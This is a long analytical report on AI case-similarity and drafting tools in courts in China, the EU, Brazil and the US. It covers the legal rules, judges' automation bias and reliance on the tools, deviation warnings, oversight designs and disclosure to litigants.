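The commission on the efficiency of justice of the Council of Europe, a human rights organisation separate from the EU, adopted a non-binding ethical charter on AI in judicial systems in 2018. Its five principles cover fundamental rights, non-discrimination, quality and security, transparency, and user control. The user control principle says that a judge should be able to review the data behind a result and depart from that result because of the particular features of a case. The Council of Europe also opened a treaty on AI and human rights for signature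 in 2024. The treaty binds only the states that ratify it and has no specific rules for comparing cases.

A court that adopted either set of principles in full would still have to decide details such as how many negative flips to accept, or whether China's Article 1 means "and" or "or".

### The same words in different courts

Lim and Akdemir argue that this shared vocabulary creates an illusion of agreement. They compare common-law courts in the United States, the United Kingdom and Australia with Chinese courts on four terms:

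| Term | Common-law courts | Chinese courts |
|---|---|---|
| Reliability | accuracy in the individual case, which the parties can contest | reliability of the whole system, through central control |
| Bias | a threat to individual rights | a threat to social harmony, and a technical flaw |
| Transparency | lets parties challenge what happened | lets supervisors see what happened |
| Procedural fairness | due process for the parties | good governance of the courts |

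On reliability, Lim and Akdemir point out that common-law judges mostly deal with AI errors after the fact, for instance by fining a lawyer who cited invented cases. Chinese courts try to prevent errors by controlling the data. Their tool for suggesting similar cases learns from published judgments, and the authorities may leave out controversial ones. A judge who relies on the tool will not find the omitted cases, however accurate it is on the cases in its database. Lim and Akdemir qualify this contrast by noting that Chinese judges still have to apply the law to the facts before them, and that common-law countries increasingly issue guidance on whole systems.

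They deliberately leave out European civil-law courts, which they expect to share much of the common-law understanding. Comparing the AI Act with China's 2022 opinions is therefore a useful test of the argument, and the result on transparency is mixed. Article 13 requires providers to inform the court that uses the tool, not the parties, and the registration and documentation rules make the tool visible to authorities. These requirements are closer to the Chinese model than to a party's right to challenge a match. The clearest difference from the Chinese model is Article 86, which lets the affected person ask for an explanation. The result on reliability is also mixed, since the accuracy that a provider declares under Article 15 is an average over many cases.

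Human oversight supports their argument better than their four terms do. Its wording is very similar in the two instruments, which both let a person disregard the tool's output or stop using the tool. But the surrounding rules differ. Chinese judges must search the case database and are evaluated partly on their use of it. The 2022 opinions also treat deviation warnings as part of judicial management, so a judge who ignores one may have to answer to a superior. In the EU, a provider that designed such warnings to appraise judges would probably lose the exemption because of profiling. A judge who disagrees with a tool can therefore face greater consequences in China than in the EU, although both systems allow it.

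This comparison can't establish whether the differences come from legal tradition or from politics. Lim and Akdemir reply that the two can't be separated, because court procedure reflects a view of how the state should relate to individuals. The cause matters less to a court choosing a tool than the practical consequence, which is that a supplier's claim of "transparency" is of little use until the supplier specifies who can see what.

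### Retraining and the legal criteria

The instruments differ on retraining, but none expressly requires a tool to follow the legal criteria of similarity:

| Instrument | Status | Retraining | Legal criteria of similarity |
|---|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act | binding; high-risk duties from 2 December 2027 | new assessment after a substantial modification | no express rule; accuracy must be "appropriate" |
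| Brazil's Resolution 615/2025 | binding on courts except the STF; in force | fundamental-rights check at every retraining | no express rule; audits should cover legal conformity |
| China's 2022 opinions | judicial policy for all courts | no separate procedure | no express rule |
| UNESCO guidelines and Council of Europe charter | not binding | general principles only | no express rule |

Brazil comes closest to requiring checks on similarity judgements. In the preamble to its resolution, the National Council of Justice (CNJ) calls for audits of how a tool's outputs relate to its inputs and of whether the tool meets legal and ethical standards. An auditor could reasonably take this to include checking whether a matched appeal raises the question that the theme defines. But the preamble does not mention similarity, and a preamble is a weak basis for rejecting an update to the tool.

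China's 2020 rule on searching for similar cases sets out written criteria for similarity in Article 1 and makes the judge responsible for the accuracy of the search. The judge therefore has to notice when a tool returns a case that does not meet those criteria. The rule does not require developers to build tools that apply the criteria.

A court can create the missing duty itself, through its contract with a supplier or, if it builds the tool, through its internal rules. These can define accuracy as agreement with experts who apply the relevant criteria, and require a new test whenever the model or the law changes. In the EU, a provider could then declare the level of agreement under Article 15, and the court could judge the next version against it.

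## How judges use and check the tool

Even a tool that meets a court's definition of accuracy makes mistakes, and the rules rely on a judge or court official to catch them. Whether they do depends on what the tool shows them, how much time they have and how visible the mistake is. Researchers have studied this mostly in other professions or with risk scores and drafting tools, not with judges using a similarity tool.

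### From the screen to the decision

Suppose a judge in China is deciding a loan case. The borrower says the lender sued too late, and the lender produces a letter in which the borrower acknowledged the debt. The judge pastes the facts into a similarity tool, which lists ten cases, each with a title, a score and a few highlighted sentences. The first case, with a score of 0.91, is also about a late claim on a loan of similar size. The lender lost that case, but nobody in it had acknowledged the debt.

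The judge will probably read the court's opinion before the facts. Guan, Zou and colleagues (2025), in *Designing Human-AI System for Legal Research*, studied how five Chinese legal practitioners search for precedents. The practitioners chose cases by title, went straight to the court's opinion and the disputed issues, and read the facts only if the case still looked relevant. A judge who reads this way may notice that the opinion never mentions an acknowledgment, but the omission is easy to miss if all the highlighted sentences are about the amount and the dates.

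Checking also takes time. *AI helped Shenzhen judges handle cases 50% faster* (Zheng, 2026) reports that judges in Shenzhen handled an average of 744 cases each in 2025. In a working year of 2,000 hours, that leaves about 2 hours and 41 minutes for all work on a case, including the hearing. Reading ten judgments of 8,275 characters each, the average length in LeCaRD, would take 2 hours and 46 minutes at a brisk 500 characters a minute. Many judgments are shorter, but a judge with this workload will probably read only one or two of the ten closely.

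The Chinese rules require a search report that names the platform and the search method. The report need not show which case ranked just below the top ten, which results the judge opened or why the judge rejected the others. A log of opened cases would show whether anyone had checked a match. But it would also let a court president monitor how a judge works, so the court should limit who can see it.

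### Why a missing case is harder to notice

The judge can discover that the first loan case is a poor match by reading it. But if the tool leaves out a case in which an acknowledgment saved the claim, the judge has nothing on the screen to check, and the list of ten cases still looks complete.

An unhelpful list can also mean that no relevant case exists. Suppose a relevant precedent exists for half of the questions judges search for, and the tool lists it 80% of the time. Out of 100 searches, the tool would list the precedent in 40 and miss it in 10, and the other 50 would have none to find. When a judge sees no relevant precedent, there is therefore a one in six chance (10 out of 60) that the tool missed one, and nothing on the screen shows whether it did.

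Litigants can catch some mistakes after the decision. Two US federal judges, in Mississippi and New Jersey, withdrew rulings after litigants pointed out invented quotations, nonexistent allegations and misstated case outcomes, according to the R Street Institute's *Due Processing*. Those litigants could compare the rulings with the documents they described. An overlooked precedent leaves no false sentence to check, so a party will notice the omission only if it already knows the precedent or finds it separately.

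A second search with different words can find a case that the first one missed. One lawyer whom Guan and colleagues interviewed searches separately for "year-end bonus" and "annual performance bonus", because courts use both terms for what she regards as the same issue. An encoder may find cases that use either term in a single search, but a judge can't assume that it will.

### Help with single steps of a search

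The practitioners in that study liked the idea of AI assistance but did not want a system that takes in a case and returns a finished answer. Two wanted the AI to suggest search terms for them to choose from. Another wanted it to extract only the facts and legal views relevant to one issue. One expected an AI summary to miss a legal point, and said she would use summaries for a first impression but not to decide a specific question. Another thought it more reliable for people to do the search and the AI to organise and summarise the results.

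Guan and colleagues responded with a design that helps the user at each step but leaves legal conclusions to them. The user chooses the search terms, sets how similar a case must be on each of two aspects, and can move between a case's title, main points and full text. In the loan case, the judge could make the acknowledgment one of these aspects instead of accepting a single overall score.

The participants were three junior lawyers, a legal assistant and one practitioner who gave no job title. None was a judge, and five people can't represent the profession. The study shows what they wanted, but not whether having it would help them find more relevant cases or reject more wrong ones.

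### How often people follow wrong advice

Automation bias is hard to measure in court because agreement with a tool does not prove that the tool influenced the judge. If a judge would have made the recommended decision in 68% of cases anyway, and does so in 70% after seeing the recommendation, the tool may have changed very little. Researchers need to compare these decisions with decisions in cases where judges did not see the recommendation.

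A randomised trial in Dane County, Wisconsin, used a comparison group to test the Public Safety Assessment, which scores the risk that a defendant will miss a hearing or commit a new crime if released before trial. *Man and Machine* (Dyevre and Shahvaroughi, 2026), a review of research on risk scores, describes the trial, which covered 1,891 cases, as the first field trial of its kind. Decisions followed the tool's recommendation 70% of the time, but error rates in predicting reoffending did not differ significantly from those in the comparison group. According to the Harvard Gazette (2024), a single judge made all the decisions, so the trial is weak evidence of how judges in general respond.

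Dyevre and Shahvaroughi conclude that the available evidence does not show judges relying too much on risk scores. They cite a study of sentencing in Virginia in which the influence of the recommendations declined over time. However, their review leaves out tools for finding legal information. A judge can reject a risk score by forming a different view of the defendant, but a list of similar cases is part of what the judge uses to form a view. The judge may reject several cases on the list and still rely on it too much by not looking for other cases.

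The design of a trial can also affect how closely judges appear to follow the tool. *Evaluating Prediction-based Interventions with Human Decision Makers In Mind* (2025) models a judge who responds more to recommendations when a larger share of cases include them. If judges behave this way, a pilot that shows recommendations in one case out of ten will underestimate how much the tool would influence judges if every case had one.

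The largest experiment with judges tested the effect of access to a legal assistant, not how judges react to wrong advice. Mehmood, Goessmann and Ash (2026), in *Courts of Tomorrow*, randomly assigned 1,559 Pakistani trial judges to three groups. The first group received JudgeGPT, a language model with access to Pakistani law, along with training in its use. The second received JudgeGPT and general technology training, and the third received only the general training. Districts with a typical share of judges from the first group resolved 6.3% more cases a year, and appeals fell slightly. The fall in appeals is mildly reassuring, but appeal rates are a poor test of whether judges missed precedents, because the parties may not know about those precedents either.

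The specific training also moved judges away from open-ended legal questions, whose answers take more effort to check, and towards tasks such as improving a text. A court could likewise train staff to use a similarity tool for tasks where they can check its output.

In *Stuck on Suggestions* (2026), a study of pathologists, AI generally improved performance, but automation bias in its purest form occurred in about 7% of cases. Time pressure did not make this bias more frequent, perhaps because there were too few such cases to detect a change, but it appeared to make the effects more severe. The pathologists were examining tissue images, so the 7% figure is not an estimate for judges comparing cases.

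### Whether explanations reveal errors

In one recent experiment, explanations increased both agreement with correct answers and the detection of wrong ones. *Supporting Calibrated Reliance in AI-Assisted Decision-Making* (2026) used questions from the LSAT, the US law school admission test, which examines reading and reasoning but not knowledge of the law. Participants saw an AI's answer with different kinds of support:

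| Support | Agreed with correct AI answers | Corrected wrong AI answers |
|---|---|---|
| Answer only | 62.5% | 27.5% |
| Answer and predicted probabilities | 55.0% | 35.0% |
| Answer and expert explanation | 68.3% | 36.2% |
| Answer and language model's explanation | 89.2% | 47.5% |

The language model's explanations also received the best ratings for clarity, understanding and trust, so in this experiment they did more than raise trust. Participants still left 52.5% of the wrong answers uncorrected. Some of these failures may have been unrelated to the AI, since people also get hard questions wrong without help.

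These rates imply that checking may not improve the result once a tool is accurate enough. If the rates stay the same whatever the AI's accuracy, people with its explanations reach 0.7 × 89.2% + 0.3 × 47.5% = 77% when the AI is right on 70% of questions. When it is right on 90%, they reach only 85%, because they wrongly reject more answers than they correct. The break-even point is an AI accuracy of about 81%. A court would still have reasons to require human review, but it shouldn't assume that review always reduces errors.

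In *Enhancing Understanding of Language Models with Varied Explanations* (2026), 208 people checked factual claims with AI advice and one of three kinds of explanation. They used the AI's prediction 73% of the time when it was right and 36% of the time when it was wrong. Their use of wrong predictions ranged from 32% to 39% across the three kinds of explanation. Participants rated the explanations only somewhat lower when the advice was wrong (4.56 on average, against 5.30), so a favourable rating is weak evidence that an explanation helps someone avoid a mistake.

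Participants found the evidence itself useful more often than any other information, and 64% opened both evidence documents for every claim. For a similarity tool, the earlier judgment is the evidence. An explanation can help by directing the judge to the paragraph on the disputed point, but a judgment takes much longer to check than a short document.

General warnings seem to have limited effects. Scientific American describes an experiment in which researchers warned students that ChatGPT summarises academic sources inaccurately and struggles with complex mathematics. The students then checked its summaries significantly more often, but not its mathematics. A notice that "results may contain errors" may therefore be less effective than a specific warning, such as "this search did not cover judgments before 2015".

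### Shenzhen's three steps

In Shenzhen's courts, retrieving similar cases is one part of a larger drafting system. According to Yicai's *AI参与深圳超60万件案件审理，司法公正如何保障？* (2026), the system went into use in June 2024 and has assisted with more than 600,000 cases. The Supreme People's Court has added it to a national platform, and 23 courts have been testing it. It summarises the facts, identifies the disputed issues, suggests questions for the hearing and drafts the reasoning of the judgment. The Chinese Academy of Engineering (2025) reports that it also retrieves relevant precedents.

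Liu and Li (2025), in *How do judges use large language models?*, describe a three-step pattern in which the judge makes an initial decision, the model writes reasons for it, and the judge revises those reasons. Liu told Yicai that the judge therefore makes the substantive decision. This seems right about the drafting, but the system can influence the judge earlier. A judge who has read its summary of the facts and list of disputed issues may already be deciding the case as the system framed it. If the summary leaves out the acknowledgment in the loan case, the judge may never search for cases involving acknowledgments.

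Liu worries that, in the second step, well-organised reasons for the initial decision might strengthen a judge's mistake or bias, and that the judge loses the chance to notice a weakness while writing. Liu and other researchers call this the "echo of bias", but Liu says there is not yet enough evidence to confirm it. A search for precedents could have the same effect if the system looks for cases that support a decision the judge has already made.

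Judges' opinions of the system varied. Many resisted it at first but later used it often. A senior judge who handles complex company cases valued it because it retains details. Some judges who handle small loan disputes had little use for it because those cases need little reasoning, and others thought it weak on very complex cases.

### When the preferred outcome shapes the analogy

Judges can also make biased comparisons without a tool. Eileen Braman and Thomas Nelson tested this with undergraduates and law students in two experiments published in 2007. *Flexible Legal Similarity*, a blog post, quotes their summary. Participants read an invented newspaper article that described a discrimination dispute and an earlier case cited as precedent. They were more likely to consider the earlier case analogous if its outcome supported their policy views in the new dispute. Legal training did not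 appear to reduce this effect.

The blog post infers from experiments on students that judges also see similarity where it leads to the result they want. The experiments make this plausible but do not establish it, because students, unlike judges, face no appeal and do not have to give public reasons. The summary gives no effect size. Still, the finding weakens the assumption that a human reviewer is a neutral standard for measuring the tool.

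A judge may reject a match because the tool is wrong or because the judge dislikes the outcome the earlier case supports. A high rejection rate therefore does not prove careful oversight. Dyevre and Shahvaroughi report both good and bad departures from risk scores. Some judges outperformed the algorithm, apparently because they made better use of information such as aggravating circumstances. In the Virginia study, race predicted departures from the recommendations, although it should play no role in them, and Black defendants received longer sentences.

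A court can separate the two explanations for a rejected match by asking another reviewer to compare the cases without seeing the earlier outcome. The reviewer needs a neutral statement of the facts and disputed issues from both cases, because a judgment's account of the facts often reveals who won.

### Warnings about unusual decisions

Yicai calls Shanghai's approach to digital courts mainly "error-correcting", in contrast to Shenzhen's, which assists with each task. In *从经验理性到数字理性*, 肖, 及 and 牛 (2024), who work at a Shanghai district court, propose adding deviation warnings to platforms that automatically send judges similar cases. They see these platforms as a way to apply the law more uniformly.

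A warning can put pressure even on a judge who is free to ignore it, because departing from the usual range may require an explanation and attract a superior's attention. Guan and colleagues add that Chinese lower-court judges are evaluated partly on how often higher courts amend or reverse their decisions, which already gives them a strong reason to follow precedent.

If judges conform, the warnings can also become stricter without anyone changing the rule. Suppose sentences for one type of theft average 8 months with a standard deviation of 3 months, and the tool warns about any sentence more than two standard deviations from the average. A 12-month sentence causes no warning, because the upper limit is 14 months. If judges then move every sentence halfway towards the average, the standard deviation falls to 1.5 months and the recalculated limit to 11 months. A 12-month sentence now causes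 a warning, although neither the law nor the seriousness of the theft has changed.

The argument for warnings is that some differences between judges are unjustified, and a judge who sees only their own cases can't notice them. Dyevre and Shahvaroughi describe a study of US bail decisions in which the law required judges to consider only the risk of flight or rearrest. The judges released defendants with a predicted risk of 75% nearly as often as those with a risk of 48%. Stricter judges detained more people from across the whole range of risk, not only more of the riskiest. A warning could show such a judge that similar defendants had received different treatment.

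The tool can't reveal a disparity that all judges share. If every court sentences one group too harshly, the tool will flag a fair sentence for that group as unusual. The warnings also depend on which cases are used for comparison, as the earlier example of thefts with and without violence shows. A court can reduce the pressure on judges by sending the warning only to the judge in the case, showing the comparison cases and accepting one relevant difference as a sufficient answer. It can then study repeated disparities across many anonymised cases instead of questioning a judge about each one.

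### Designs for oversight

One way to protect the judge's own view is to ask for it before showing the tool's output. *The impact of AI errors in a human-in-the-loop process* reports two experiments in which people judged defendants with algorithmic support. Wrong support reduced their accuracy, particularly when they received it before judging for themselves. In an earlier experiment, participants saw the prediction after giving their own answers and changed them in only 7% of cases. However, people who have already committed to an answer may also ignore good advice.

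Recording a judgement before seeing the tool's output works well for theme matching, where an official can write down which question an appeal raises and then compare it with the suggested theme. In an open search, the judge can't assess cases that the tool hasn't found yet, but can first record the disputed point and the decisive facts. The tool can then show the top ten cases in random order without scores, and reveal the ranking once the judge has assessed them. The scores then can't influence the judge's assessment, though the tool's choice of ten cases still can.

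However, the American Arbitration Association's *Can AI Make Lawyers Better?* reports that in a randomised study of about 100 law students, those who used AI early in a sequence of tasks later did better when working without it. The study, described in Minnesota Law's *AI and the Future of Human Legal Reasoning*, examined how students learn and work. It did not test whether they would reject a wrong precedent.

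Another design shows the strongest dissimilar case, one that closely resembles the pending case but differs on a point that may decide it. In the loan case, the tool would show a case with an acknowledgment next to the one without, and the judge would have to ask which matches the file. This could counter both the echo of bias and the tendency to prefer a welcome outcome. But showing one case on each side can suggest that the law is evenly divided when 95 earlier decisions went one way and five the other, so the tool should also show how many decisions went each way. The tool may also fail to find the contrasting case, especially if it uses the same encoder for the search.

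Courts often ask for reasons only when someone rejects a suggestion, which makes accepting it easier. If a rejection takes five minutes to explain and an acceptance takes one click, an official with 60 suggestions a day would need five hours to reject them all but only about a minute to accept them all. Requiring a sentence of explanation for both removes much of this difference. The sentence should name the legal question the cases share or the difference between them, because an official could copy a phrase such as "the cases are similar" without reading anything.

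Second review catches more errors if the second reviewer works independently. If each reviewer misses half of the wrong matches, two independent reviewers together miss a quarter. If the second reviewer sees that a colleague has approved the match and usually agrees, the share stays close to half. Reviewing every match twice takes a lot of work, so a court can limit second review to a random sample, matches with scores near the threshold and matches that would suspend an appeal. The second reviewer has to run a separate search to find missing cases, preferably with another method.

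None of these designs has a known error rate for judges checking similar cases. Williams (2026), in *From Process to Evidence*, argues that users can't rely on legal AI to the right degree unless they know how often it fails, how serious the failures are and how easy they are to detect. He thinks courts substitute procedures for that evidence and leave judges to improvise their own tests. A court can measure how easy failures are to detect in a training exercise, by giving staff old cases with some deliberately wrong matches and missing precedents and counting how many of these errors they find with each design.

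### What the parties can find out

The parties have a strong reason to look for mistakes and usually know the facts well, but they can't contest a similarity judgement they don't know about. A party without access to earlier judgments also can't easily find a better comparison. Yicai reports that the number of judgments published on China's public website fell from 19.2 million in 2020 to about 5 million in 2023, then recovered to nearly 11 million in 2025. A national collection that opened in January 2024 is available only to court staff. If a court's tool searches that collection, a party may be unable to repeat the search or show that a more relevant case is missing.

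Ferrari, Narang and Chien (2025) describe the US judiciary's approach to AI as more cautious and fragmented than China's. Even so, in a survey reported in Bloomberg Government's *Most Federal Judges Have Used AI for Court Work, Study Finds* (2026), over 60% of responding federal judges said they had used an AI tool at least once in their work, most commonly for legal research. Only 112 of the 500 judges sampled replied, so the true share could be quite different.

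The parties may learn little about a court's tool, as California's 2026 pilot shows. Los Angeles County Superior Court is testing Learned Hand, which writes research memos and drafts rulings. Its memos can also determine which precedents a judge reads, although it is not a similarity tool. According to the Los Angeles Times' *AI pilot program in L.A. County courts will help judges craft rulings*, half a dozen civil judges received access and must review and edit its drafts before adopting them. The court told CalMatters that it tests the tool on motions judges have already decided, although the contract allows tests on live cases.

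This court and Riverside County's, which is running its own test, require judges to disclose generative AI use only if the AI wrote an entire document. A judge who edits one paragraph of an AI draft, or relies on an AI memo that omits a precedent, therefore does not have to tell the parties. State rules require judges to consider disclosure but do not compel it. Both courts refused to tell CalMatters whether plaintiffs know that AI is being tested on their cases.

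The company says its software checks each sentence of a draft against the cited sources and links to those sources so a judge can check them too. This can expose an invented or misdescribed case, but not a relevant case that the draft omits. The county's district attorney and a judge outside the pilot worry that an AI draft could influence a judge who has not yet formed a view.

Disclosure may cause problems for the courts. Chen, Hermstrüwer and colleagues (2026) write in *Mitigating the judicial human–AI fairness gap* that people perceive decisions by machines as less fair than decisions by human judges. Parties could also use disclosure to start side disputes about the software. A court can limit these disputes by disclosing the tool's role and the cases it suggested, without releasing the source code in every case.

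The timing of disclosure matters as much as its content. If a tool matches an appeal to a theme, the court should tell the appellant which question the appeal supposedly raises before suspending it, and let the appellant reply that it raises a different one. In an ordinary search, the parties should see the list while they can still submit other cases. If they learn of it only from a note in the final judgment, they can respond only by appealing.
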